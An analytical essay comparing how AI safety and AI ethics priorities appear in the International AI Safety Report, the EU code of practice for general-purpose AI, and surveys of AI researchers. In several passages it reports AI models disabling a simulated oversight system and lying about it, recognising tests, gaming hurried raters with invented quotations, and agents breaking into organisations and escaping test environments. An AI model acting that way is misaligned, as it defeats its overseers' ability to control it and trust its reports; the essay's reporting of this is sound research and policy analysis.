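Bengio and colleagues deliberately narrowed the report. Their scope statement limits the edition to "emerging risks", which they define as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. They acknowledge in a footnote that this makes it narrower than the 2025 edition, "which also addressed issues such as bias, environmental impacts, privacy, and copyright".

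The writers justify the change in scope mainly by arguing that policymakers most need a careful summary where scientific understanding is weakest, and that other bodies can assess the broader effects of AI. They also cite the declaration that governments issued at Bletchley Park, which emphasised misuse, control and cybersecurity in frontier AI. But it also recognised fairness, accountability and privacy, so it could equally have justified the old scope. Bengio writes that the change followed "extensive consultation", but does not name the people or governments he consulted.

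The first reason does not match what the report kept. The report describes the evidence on harm from AI-generated media as robust, yet it has a section on that harm. The evidence on bias against disabled people was thin in January 2025, and the report dropped that topic along with the rest of the section on bias.

The word "frontier" does not explain the choice of harms either. In their November update, Bengio and colleagues reported that modified open-weight image generators had become the most common tools for making AI-generated sexual images of children. Such models, which anyone can download, trail the most advanced closed ones. The 2026 report was right to cover this abuse, but it could have included bias on the same grounds. Its selection seems to reflect a judgement about which harms matter most to ministers, as well as about evidence.

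The second reason depends on the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the International AI Safety Report names as one of the bodies that consider the broader concerns. The UN General Assembly created the 40-expert panel in August 2025, and it had not yet published an assessment when the report's 2026 edition came out. The report therefore dropped bias and privacy before the panel had shown how it would treat them.

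Both bodies summarise research for governments, and a division of labour between them could work well. The UN panel could cover discrimination in much more depth than a chapter of a safety report can. But separate experts would then cover each community's main concerns in separate documents. A minister who read only the safety report would learn a lot about hacking but little about discrimination.

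### What a name on the list means

The January 2025 edition brought together people from both sides of the 2023 dispute. The writers included Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit AI systems; Emma Strubell, known for measuring the energy used to train language models; and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, who is sceptical of many claims about AI's abilities. The senior advisers included Alondra Nelson, who had co-written the *Science* article in favour of a sociotechnical approach; Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote a textbook on fairness in machine learning; and Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction. The secretariat also thanked Shannon Vallor, who had criticised Britain's first AI taskforce.

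Ethics and safety researchers collaborated on the report on a larger scale than at Anthropic or OpenAI. How closely they worked together is less clear, because the list of contributors gives names and employers but not who wrote which section. Raji, for example, may have debated loss of control with safety researchers or may not have worked on that section at all.

Writing or advising on the report does not imply agreement with it. According to its disclaimer, the text does not represent the views of any particular individual involved, including Bengio. The contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". An adviser could object to a paragraph and find it unchanged in the final version. The contributors' participation shows that they considered the project worth their time, but it does not show that Narayanan finds extinction plausible or that Russell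 would put audits of hiring software first.

The interim edition had a section headed "Differing views", but neither of the later full editions has one. They still mention that "some experts" consider a risk implausible, but don't identify which contributors do.

Raji and Strubell are not among the contributors to the 2026 edition. Nelson, Narayanan, Hinton and Russell remained senior advisers, and Kapoor was again a writer. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who co-wrote the study of how to bridge the two fields, joined the writing group. David Duvenaud, who worked on Anthropic's study of users' judgement, also joined. Carina Prunkl, one of the two lead writers, had co-written the paper by Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues on the distraction argument. The report's scope narrowed while people from both communities still took part.

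### Did the report neglect bias?

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, a study of who publishes with whom, Roytburg and Miller (2025) accuse landmark international reports on AI safety of focusing heavily on technical control and existential risk while "largely neglecting" bias and fairness. Their example is the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report.

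The text of that edition does not support them. Its section on bias is eight pages long, compared with ten for loss of control and eleven for the environment. It cites about 110 works not cited earlier, nearly twice as many as the section on loss of control. It discusses race, gender, age, disability and political opinion, and traces bias through eight stages of building and using a system, from collecting data to learning from users' feedback. The report also lists biased outputs among the harms that are "already well established".

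Roytburg and Miller's case would be stronger if it covered only remedies. The interim edition's chapter on reducing risks had a separate section on technical approaches to fairness. The equivalent chapter in the January 2025 edition had a section on privacy but none on fairness, and the writers moved most of their discussion of remedies into the section on bias.

The criticism better fits the 2026 edition, which came out after the paper. Existential risk does not dominate even there, as the edition has more than three times as many pages on malicious use as on loss of control.

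### The evidence on bias and on loss of control

The January 2025 edition is the best place to compare how the report treats a present harm and a possible catastrophe, because it has a full section on each. The section on bias relies mostly on tests of real systems. Researchers had documented racial bias in facial recognition, predictions of reoffending and healthcare tools. Image generators reproduced stereotypes about occupations, and language models responded differently to African American English than to standard American English.

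The International AI Safety Report states with confidence that bias occurs and causes harm, but is less certain about the details. Some studies of CV screening found that models favoured white women's names over Black women's, while others found the worst results for Black or Hispanic men. The report calls the evidence on people with several disadvantages "nascent and inconclusive". It adds that there is still no clear way to measure bias in general, or to tell when a developer has reduced it enough.

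The International AI Safety Report says that it may be impossible to satisfy every definition of fairness at once, but that developers can often come close on several. Part of the reason is mathematical. Suppose a bank's model approves 80% of the applicants who would repay a loan and 20% of those who would not, whichever group they belong to. In a group of 100 where 50 would repay, it approves 40 good borrowers and 10 bad ones, so 80% of the approved applicants repay. In another group of 100 where only 20 would repay, it approves 16 good borrowers and 16 bad ones, so only half of the approved applicants repay. The model's error rates are the same for both groups, but its approvals are much less reliable in the second. The bank can't equalize both the error rates and the reliability of approvals unless the groups repay at the same rate or the model never approves a bad borrower.

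The International AI Safety Report had no real cases of loss of control to count, so it relied on laboratory experiments, mathematical models and expert opinion. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an AI system for picking up a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place, and the system learned to go there. When the researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old location. In another experiment, people with little time rated a model's summaries of texts. The model learned to write more convincing summaries instead of more accurate ones, and it often invented quotations.

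These experiments show that a system can learn the wrong goal, but not that it would resist human control. For the second claim, the International AI Safety Report turns to mathematical models. Most goals are easier to achieve without interference, so a sufficiently capable system with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The report points out that some of the key models falsely assume that a system is equally likely to draw any possible lesson from its training. It also notes that researchers have a poor understanding of what it means for a current AI model to have a "goal".

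The International AI Safety Report describes a broad consensus that AI could not yet escape human control, and wide disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, others thought it likely, and others gave it a modest probability but took it seriously because the damage could be great. The report gives no probability of its own.

The International AI Safety Report accepts weaker evidence for loss of control than for bias, but it also claims much less about loss of control. This seems a reasonable way to treat a danger that nobody can study after the fact. The report calls the underlying problem the "evidence dilemma", in which governments may waste effort on the wrong measures if they act early, or act too late if they wait for proof. With bias, governments already have proof of harm but lack a reliable remedy.

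By 2026 the evidence on loss of control had grown. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight system and then made false statements about what they had done. Models had also become better at recognising when they were being tested. The report draws on research published before December 2025 and still places such behaviour mainly in laboratories. The break-ins at real organisations in 2026 have made that part of it out of date.

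The explanation of the risk also became more sociotechnical. In January 2025, the International AI Safety Report said the risk depended mainly on whether AI systems would become able to undermine control and whether they would use that ability. The 2026 edition added another factor, the setting in which people deploy a system. For example, a system that can rent cloud computers has far more opportunities to copy itself than a customer service chatbot does. The edition adds that competition can push companies to grant such access too soon or to spend less on safeguards. An AI ethics researcher would recognise this kind of explanation, even though the edition has no section on bias.

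### One volume, separate subjects

Both full editions of the International AI Safety Report cover each risk separately, following a similar plan that runs from key findings to gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. The report does not measure the risks on a common scale or rank them. A minister with money for one new programme would find good reasons to work on both bias and loss of control, but no help in choosing between them. Leaving the risks unranked suits a report that avoids recommendations, and it is probably one reason why so many people with different priorities could contribute. Their joint work is therefore not evidence that they share priorities.

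The January 2025 report misses at least one obvious connection. Its section on bias warns that training a model on people's ratings can introduce new biases, depending on who gives the ratings. Its section on loss of control describes the hurried raters who rewarded invented quotations. Both problems arise because a company relies on a limited group of people to judge its model, but the report treats them separately.

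An earlier edition of the International AI Safety Report also connected other concerns of AI ethics to AI safety. It said that legal disputes over copyright had led AI companies to reveal less about their training data, which made it harder for outsiders to study the safety of their models. It also said that market concentration could become a safety problem, because a single fault could disrupt many hospitals and banks at once if they all relied on the same few systems. The 2026 edition no longer has the sections that made these connections.

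The new section on human autonomy makes up for some of this loss. The January 2025 report distinguished "active" loss of control, in which an AI system undermines its overseers, from "passive" loss of control, in which people hand over decisions and stop checking them. The 2026 report discusses scenarios similar to the passive kind partly under human autonomy, together with companion chatbots and early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking. Both communities already study how people come to defer to AI, so they can use the same evidence on this topic at least.

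## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies which dangers to examine before they release a powerful model. It had to be more selective than the International AI Safety Report, which could cover both bias and loss of control because it did not require anyone to act on either. Independent experts drafted the code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Their first two drafts put large-scale discrimination on the same compulsory list as biological weapons and loss of control. The final text keeps biological weapons and loss of control on that list but lets each company decide whether it needs to examine discrimination.

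### What the law means by systemic risk

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, came into force in August 2024. It places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model is powerful enough to qualify if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the European Commission can designate others. Companies must test these models, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks.

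The Act defines systemic risk in three parts. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm "public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, or the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale through the products other companies build on the models.

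The definition therefore lists fundamental rights alongside safety. As CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) notes, the Act's introductory text also names harmful bias and discrimination among the risks. But the word "specific" in the definition left room to argue that discrimination fell outside it, because older and weaker models discriminate too.

The code explains how to carry out these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies have a strong incentive to sign because regulators will assume that a company following the code complies with the law. However, the code itself says that following it is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance.

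A company that signs the code first identifies its model's systemic risks and works out how each could lead to harm. It then tests the model, estimates each risk and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The company must complete this process before it puts the model on the market, and report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Only the risks identified in the first step go through the rest of the process, so it mattered a great deal which risks the drafters listed.

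### The list from draft to draft

Around 1,000 participants attended the first meeting in September 2024, according to *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. Companies that build general-purpose models made up only 4% of them, but the AI Office held separate workshops for these companies, where CSIS expected the most important discussions to happen. Yoshua Bengio, who also led the International AI Safety Report, chaired the working group on technical safeguards.

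In the table, "assess" means every signatory had to treat the risk as systemic. "Consider" means a signatory had to think about the risk but could conclude that it wasn't systemic.

| Risk | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
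| Loss of control | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Large-scale manipulation | Assess | Assess | Assess | Assess |
| Large-scale discrimination | Assess | Assess, if illegal | Optional | Consider |
| Sexual images of children or of adults without consent | Open question | Consider | Optional | Consider |

The law firm Latham & Watkins lists the use of AI to automate AI research as the sixth compulsory risk in the first draft. In December the drafters made this part of loss of control. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) would have signatories "commit to treating the following as systemic risks" and lists five, including discrimination. The drafters had narrowed this to illegal discrimination and excluded deliberate misuse. They were thinking of models that make important decisions about large numbers of people or pass on a bias to many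 products.

In March 2025 the drafters moved discrimination to an appendix of risks "for potential consideration", and critics accused them of making human rights optional. The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) partly reversed this. Companies must identify four "specified systemic risks" and list other possible ones. For that list they "will draw upon" examples that include non-discrimination, privacy, the environment and sexual abuse material. They then decide which of these meet the legal definition.

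A company must therefore consider discrimination, but it can conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of it. If it finds that the model does pose such a risk, it must test for discrimination and decide how much risk is acceptable, as it would for biological weapons.

Some readers took the chapter to be mainly about catastrophe. A month after the final text came out, METR (2025) updated a sample safety framework for AI companies, based mainly on the code. METR wrote it for a developer concerned with "potential catastrophic risks".

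### Why discrimination left the compulsory list

CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), an open letter about the March draft, is the fullest response to the drafters' reasons. Its 16 signatories included the European branch of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the children's charity 5Rights. They complained that companies would now choose which risks to look for, and that outside evaluators would examine only those risks.

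According to the letter, the drafters wanted to make compliance "as easy as possible" by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of those frameworks meaningfully addressed human rights and child abuse material. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) had already criticised the first draft for following the priorities of the largest developers.

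The code departs in part from company practice. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks it tracks, but three months later the final text still made it compulsory to assess the risk of manipulation. Anthropic and OpenAI had already tested their models for discrimination, but had not said what result would stop a release. The drafters could have asked them to set that limit, as they did for the four specified risks.

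The drafters also argued that harm to rights arises more clearly in finished products than in the underlying model. This is close to the sociotechnical view, since a biased model does more damage in hiring software than in a poetry app. But here the argument reduced the model developer's duties. Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute countered by comparing models to car engines, which have to meet safety standards even though manufacturers build different vehicles around them. The drafters applied the argument unevenly, keeping manipulation on the list even though Hugging Face had said it depends too much on context to evaluate in the model alone.

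They argued on legal grounds that a systemic risk must come from the abilities of the most advanced models. Applied very strictly, this argument would also remove cyberattacks from the list, because older models can help with them too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025), a legal analysis, therefore argues for testing whether the risk is significantly higher in the most advanced models.

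Suppose an old model gives poorer teenagers worse career advice in 8% of a million conversations, and a new one does so in 5% of 50 million. The new model is less biased, but it gives worse advice 2.5 million times, compared with 80,000 for the old one. The legal analysis concludes that large-scale discrimination qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because people use advanced models for so many purposes, though it acknowledges mixed evidence on whether bias grows with a model's size. The drafters could also reply that the higher number comes from the new model's popularity rather than its abilities. Their reading of the law was defensible, but the Act did not require it.

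Some of the Act's negotiators thought the drafters had misread it. In a letter to the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, published by Fortune (2025), they said they had never meant to make these assessments voluntary. Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Fortune that the political climate might have influenced the change. The civil-society groups feared that the chairs were under "huge pressure" to shorten the code so that more companies would sign.

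When the final text came out, Benifei and another member of the European Parliament welcomed it as a "compromise", according to Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice*. It was not yet clear whether the major AI companies would sign.

### Who defended which list

Some safety and ethics researchers were on the same side of the dispute. The Future Society and Pour Demain, two think tanks that work on the dangers of advanced AI, signed the letter. They asked for discrimination to be restored to the list but did not ask for loss of control to be removed.

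Some research connected with AI safety also supported a broad list. *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) listed discrimination and the large-scale erosion of rights among the systemic risks found in academic literature. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) reported experts' views on four categories of systemic risk, including harmful bias and discrimination. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute co-wrote both. They came out before the March draft, so they show how these researchers understood the law rather than how they responded to the change.

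No AI ethics researcher seems to have argued publicly for removing discrimination from the code's list of risks. Hugging Face came closest when it asked how discrimination at scale relates to anything a developer can measure in a model. But it considered discrimination better supported by evidence than most of the other risks in the first draft.

Hugging Face wanted a shorter compulsory list. Its *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the March draft, called cyberattacks the most concrete of the four remaining risks and suggested making the other three optional. It described loss of control as closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It also objected that small developers who share their models openly can't prove they have dealt with a danger when scientists don't agree on how to measure it. The remark about science fiction looks wrong now that agents have broken into Hugging Face's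 own systems, in July 2026, but the objection about small developers still holds.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff the week before enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

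Loss of control has dominated the public debate about enforcement. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. In October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism of the pace and resources of enforcement. Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the rules and pointed to AI agents that had escaped their test environments and deceived people.

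The European Commission's guidance *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that companies must assign people internally to oversee, manage and monitor systemic risks and to check that the controls work. If a company decides that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model, the code doesn't require it to assign anyone these jobs for discrimination.

The drafters' argument that others would deal with discrimination has weakened since 2025. It relied on the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as hiring software. The EU has postponed those rules until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Europe's older discrimination laws still apply, but they don't require developers to test a model before releasing it.

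From 2 December 2026, the amendment that postponed the high-risk rules also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent. The ban goes further than campaigners' earlier request that companies assess this danger.

### Agreement about the law and disagreement about what to cut

The letter about the March draft is better evidence of shared priorities than a joint workshop or a long list of contributors. Groups concerned with rights and groups concerned with advanced AI asked for the same binding rule, and both objected to letting companies choose which risks mattered. But the think tanks did not have to give up anything to support making discrimination a compulsory risk category again, because loss of control would have remained one too.

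The drafters shortened the list of systemic risks by removing discrimination and kept loss of control, while Hugging Face, which also wanted a shorter list, would have made loss of control optional. The drafters' choice may reflect their view of the law and of what companies would sign, as well as their own priorities. Whatever the reason, the code requires every signatory to treat loss of control as a systemic risk but lets each company decide whether discrimination is one.

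## What AI researchers say worries them

The people who argued over the EU's code mostly spoke for think tanks, companies and campaign groups. Surveys reach individual researchers, many of whom belong to neither AI ethics nor AI safety. Their answers depend heavily on how the question is asked. Few researchers name extinction or bias when they can name only one worry, but most take several dangers seriously when they can judge each one separately.

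### The survey of 2023 and its critics

In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research organisation with a focus on existential risk, surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in journals. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Half of the respondents answered 5% or more. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, headlines in January 2024 reported this as a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, which left out the loss of human power.

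Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), was one of about 20,000 researchers whom Grace's team invited to take a survey. He declined after reading the questions, some of which required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build a machine better than humans at every task. He thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam regretted taking part because the questions did not specify how AI would kill everyone. He called such vague ideas a "smokescreen" that drew attention away from more urgent problems.

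Grace replied that at least one survey should ask about existential risk, and that different concerns about AI together give a general reason to be careful. Critics also pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.

The result still has some value, although the objection to the framing is fair. A respondent who found the idea absurd could give a very low number, and half of the respondents answered below 5%. But the figure is a poor measure of worry. Someone can answer 5% because a form asks for a number, and then not think about extinction again for a year.

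Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote "Stochastic Parrots," pointed out that Grace's team still had not recruited from FAccT or AIES, though it had recruited from more conferences than in its earlier polls. This problem matters more for comparing the two communities, because AI ethics researchers could take part only if they had also published at a venue on the team's list. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what they think.

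Most respondents were worried about social and political dangers, though headlines about the survey focused on extinction. *Researchers Weigh in on AI Concerns*, from America's New Majority Project, gives figures that apparently come from the same poll. It reports that 86% of researchers were substantially or extremely concerned about AI spreading false information, 79% about the manipulation of public opinion, and 73% about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. If the same people answered all three questions, at least 59% were concerned about both false information and authoritarian control.

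### One worry each

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London asked researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They chose this format because they thought that asking for probabilities concealed how uncertain and varied researchers' views were.

O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to an online archive since 2020 to take a survey. They received answers between 20 June and 22 July 2024 and analysed 4,260, about 4% of the number invited. They believe this is the largest survey of AI researchers so far. Of the respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations and 81% were men.

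In all, 3,718 people answered the open question. Team members read the answers and sorted them into 51 categories, giving each answer up to three. The table shows ten of the categories.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse, meaning incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
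| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

No single worry dominated. O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise the last row, presenting it as a corrective to AI safety's focus on long-term, speculative risks. They conclude that researchers mostly see AI as a "normal technology" whose dangers come from how people use it.

The figure shows that extinction was not the main worry of most AI researchers in 2024, although a newspaper reader might have thought it was. It is much weaker evidence that they dismissed the risk. Bias was only 1.1 points higher, a difference of about 40 people. Anyone who takes 3.4% to mean that researchers don't worry about extinction would have to take 4.5% to mean the same about bias, which O'Donovan and colleagues do not conclude.

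The categories also split AI safety concerns. Someone who wrote about losing control of AI might appear under "alignment and control" but not "existential risk". Together, the two categories cover between 4.0% and 7.4% of answers, depending on how many answers received both labels. The higher figure would put them just above jobs. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story", because a larger group worried about control or alignment.

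Malicious use, the largest category, could include both voice-cloning fraud and a terrorist attack with a new virus. Safety researchers have studied the second danger for years. However, the sample answer that O'Donovan and colleagues print for this category comes from someone who says they aren't worried about a superintelligence going rogue. Karanam adds that few respondents described a specific misuse, so it is unclear how many had a catastrophe in mind.

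A survey question that lets researchers name only one worry also can't show whether the same person has two. Suppose 100 researchers are all seriously worried about both bias and loss of control, and 60 of them are slightly more worried about bias. The survey would report 60% for bias and 40% for loss of control. It would report the same percentages for a group split into two hostile camps, with 60 researchers who worry only about bias and consider loss of control a fantasy, and 40 who hold the opposite view.

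When the University College London survey asked an open question about respondents' main worry, only 3.8% named inequality. But when it asked directly, a large majority worried that AI would harm some members of the public more than others. Existential risk could also worry many more respondents than named it, but the published results include no similar direct question about it.

Some answers mentioned more than one thing, so the percentages for all 51 categories add up to about 137%. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often bias and loss of control appeared in the same answer, which would be a useful first measure of overlap.

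### Who worries about what

Women were about twice as likely as men to name bias (8% against 4%). O’Donovan and colleagues had expected researchers from marginalised groups to set different priorities. More than four in five respondents were men, so the overall figure for bias mostly reflects men's answers. With equal numbers of men and women, it would have been about 6%.

Respondents' concerns also varied with their views about AGI. About half agreed that AGI was inevitable and a quarter disagreed. Among those who agreed, 5% named existential risk or alignment as a concern and 2% named hype. The figures among those who disagreed were 1% and 10%. Bristow and colleagues had traced many of the field's other disagreements to a similar question.

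In the same comparison, people who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than the sceptics to name privacy (5% against 2%), even though privacy is a classic subject of AI ethics. This doesn't prove that they cared more about privacy, since the sceptics may have used their one answer on hype. But it does make it harder to treat a belief in AGI as a sign that someone ignores present harms. That belief doesn't identify safety researchers either, because people who considered AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible, which most safety researchers oppose.

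### Tool or agent

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field looked for the beliefs behind these differences. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Field surveyed 111 experts, most of them academics who had published on machine learning, and asked how much they agreed with nine statements.

About 78% of the experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. The two figures add up to more than 100%, so at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. These views are consistent, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve concern. The 78% therefore includes many people who would not put catastrophic risk first.

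Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Experts in the first see AI as a controllable tool. They tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can switch off a system that misbehaves, and that the risks are overstated. Experts in the second see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control and will develop a drive to preserve itself. The clusters show which beliefs go together, though someone could easily hold a mixture, and Field doesn't count how many people belong to each.

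The safety researchers in the sample mostly disagreed with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated. Their average response was 1.57 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. However, all nine of the safety researchers' averages are multiples of one seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered. Most of the safety researchers Field invited came from the same fellowship in Cambridge that supported the survey, so they may not be typical of the field.

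Field suggests that sceptics may be sceptical because they don't know the research. In the survey, 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek some of the same things, such as their own survival. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated, but the correlation was weak (−0.23). The causation could also run the other way, since researchers who find the danger implausible have little reason to read about it. Field also gave participants short texts about AI risk, including one by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and their views hardly changed. Short texts can't cover all the research, but this result doesn't support the idea that ignorance is the main cause of scepticism.

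Field compared safety researchers with other AI experts and had no separate group for AI ethics. None of the nine statements was about discrimination, privacy or labour. The two clusters therefore reflect a disagreement within computer science about what AI will become, which overlaps with the 2023 dispute but isn't the same. One participant's view didn't fit neatly on either side of these disputes. They thought the biggest misconception was that a catastrophe would come from rogue AI, when it could come from slow social damage such as inequality and fake news.

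### What 272 experts considered most severe

Comparing present harms directly with possible catastrophes requires using the same scale for both. Saeri, Graham and colleagues attempted this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) using the Delphi method, in which experts give their judgements anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had 272 participants from 37 countries and ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. The panel included university researchers, risk managers at large companies, government policymakers, and staff of the British and Korean safety institutes, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*.

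The experts considered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI that pursues its own goals. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. If an expert gives 20 points to level 2 (minor), 40 to level 3 (substantial), 30 to level 4 (severe) and 10 to level 5 (catastrophic), they expect an average severity of 3.3 and a 10% chance of catastrophe. The experts did this twice, first assuming that governments and organisations took no additional measures, and then assuming that they took practical, cost-effective ones.

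Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks were rated most severe, each averaging 3.49. Concentration of power followed at 3.47 and false information at 3.44. The differences among these five are too small to matter. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse or accident, and "competitive dynamics" means a race that leads developers to release unsafe systems. The list includes concerns from both communities, since "Stochastic Parrots" had also warned of concentrated power and synthetic media.

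The experts estimated that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if no additional measures were taken. With practical measures, five remained above 10%. The table gives the chances for those five and two others.

| Risk | No additional measures | Practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Environmental harm | More than 10% | 12% |
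| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Inequality and unemployment | More than 10% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts thought that, with practical measures in place, environmental harm and inequality were more likely to become catastrophic than AI pursuing its own goals, which safety researchers call misalignment. By contrast, the 2026 International AI Safety Report and the EU's code both give more prominence to loss of control than to the environment.

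The result is fragile, however. Only 34 of the 272 experts claimed expertise in environmental harm, and the experts rated only the risks they knew about. A difference of three points between groups of that size could easily be due to chance. The experts may also have imagined different measures, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description short.

### What counts as a catastrophe

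Saeri and colleagues used the word "catastrophic" more broadly than most safety researchers do. A risk reached this top level if it killed more than a million people, caused more than $100 billion in financial losses, or led to global democratic collapse or "systemic oppression at global scale". MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, explains that when a risk could cause several kinds of harm, experts had to use the highest level that applied. Financial losses alone could therefore make a risk catastrophic.

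This affects how to read the panel's figures on discrimination. One expert thought that even with practical measures, it would be hard to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year. Added up over five years, that cost would reach the $100 billion threshold. Another expert gave discrimination a 70% chance of substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm, and no chance of catastrophe. The two may have agreed about how AI treats people and differed only about how to rate it on the scale.

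The scale also contains moral judgements. "Widespread to institutionalized discrimination" is at the same level as accidents that kill between one and 99 people. Some AI ethics researchers might consider that level too low for a system that denies jobs to a whole minority, while some safety researchers might consider it too high because nobody has died. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions within a level may not be equivalent. A single scale makes the comparison possible, but people who disagree with the scale have no reason to accept the ranking.

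Discrimination was not among the five most severe risks. Assuming practical measures were taken, the experts' estimate of its chance of causing a catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, compared with 9% for misalignment. Misalignment was therefore at most about four points ahead, a much smaller gap than the one between the two risks' positions in the EU's code. But the experts didn't necessarily expect similar outcomes, because the catastrophe level has no upper limit, and misalignment could in principle end in extinction, whereas discrimination is already happening.

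The two figures also come from partly different people. A hundred panel members claimed expertise in discrimination and 125 in misalignment, and Saeri and colleagues warn that people may be especially worried about their own specialities. If each community exaggerates the risk it studies, the averages could be close even though the two communities disagree.

However, many experts must have rated subjects from both fields, because on average each claimed expertise in more than eight of the 24 risks. That suggests the two fields share many topics, at least among people willing to join such a panel. The main results combine everyone's answers, so they don't show whether specialists in discrimination rated misalignment lower than safety specialists did. The data are public, so someone could make that comparison among the people who rated both.

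### When experts had to choose

Saeri and colleagues also let every expert, whatever their speciality, choose up to three of the 24 risks as their greatest concerns. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and deliberate disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). Dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality were each chosen by 21.6%. If every expert had made three choices and these had been spread evenly, each risk would have been chosen by 12.5%.

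About three quarters of the panel didn't pick even the most popular choice, so there was no consensus on what matters most. The disagreement doesn't match the two camps of 2023 either. The leading choices include weapons, which safety researchers emphasise, and concentrated power, which AI ethics researchers have long criticised. Picking three concerns lets people express a mix more easily than picking one, as in the University College London survey, but the percentages still don't show which concerns the same person combined.

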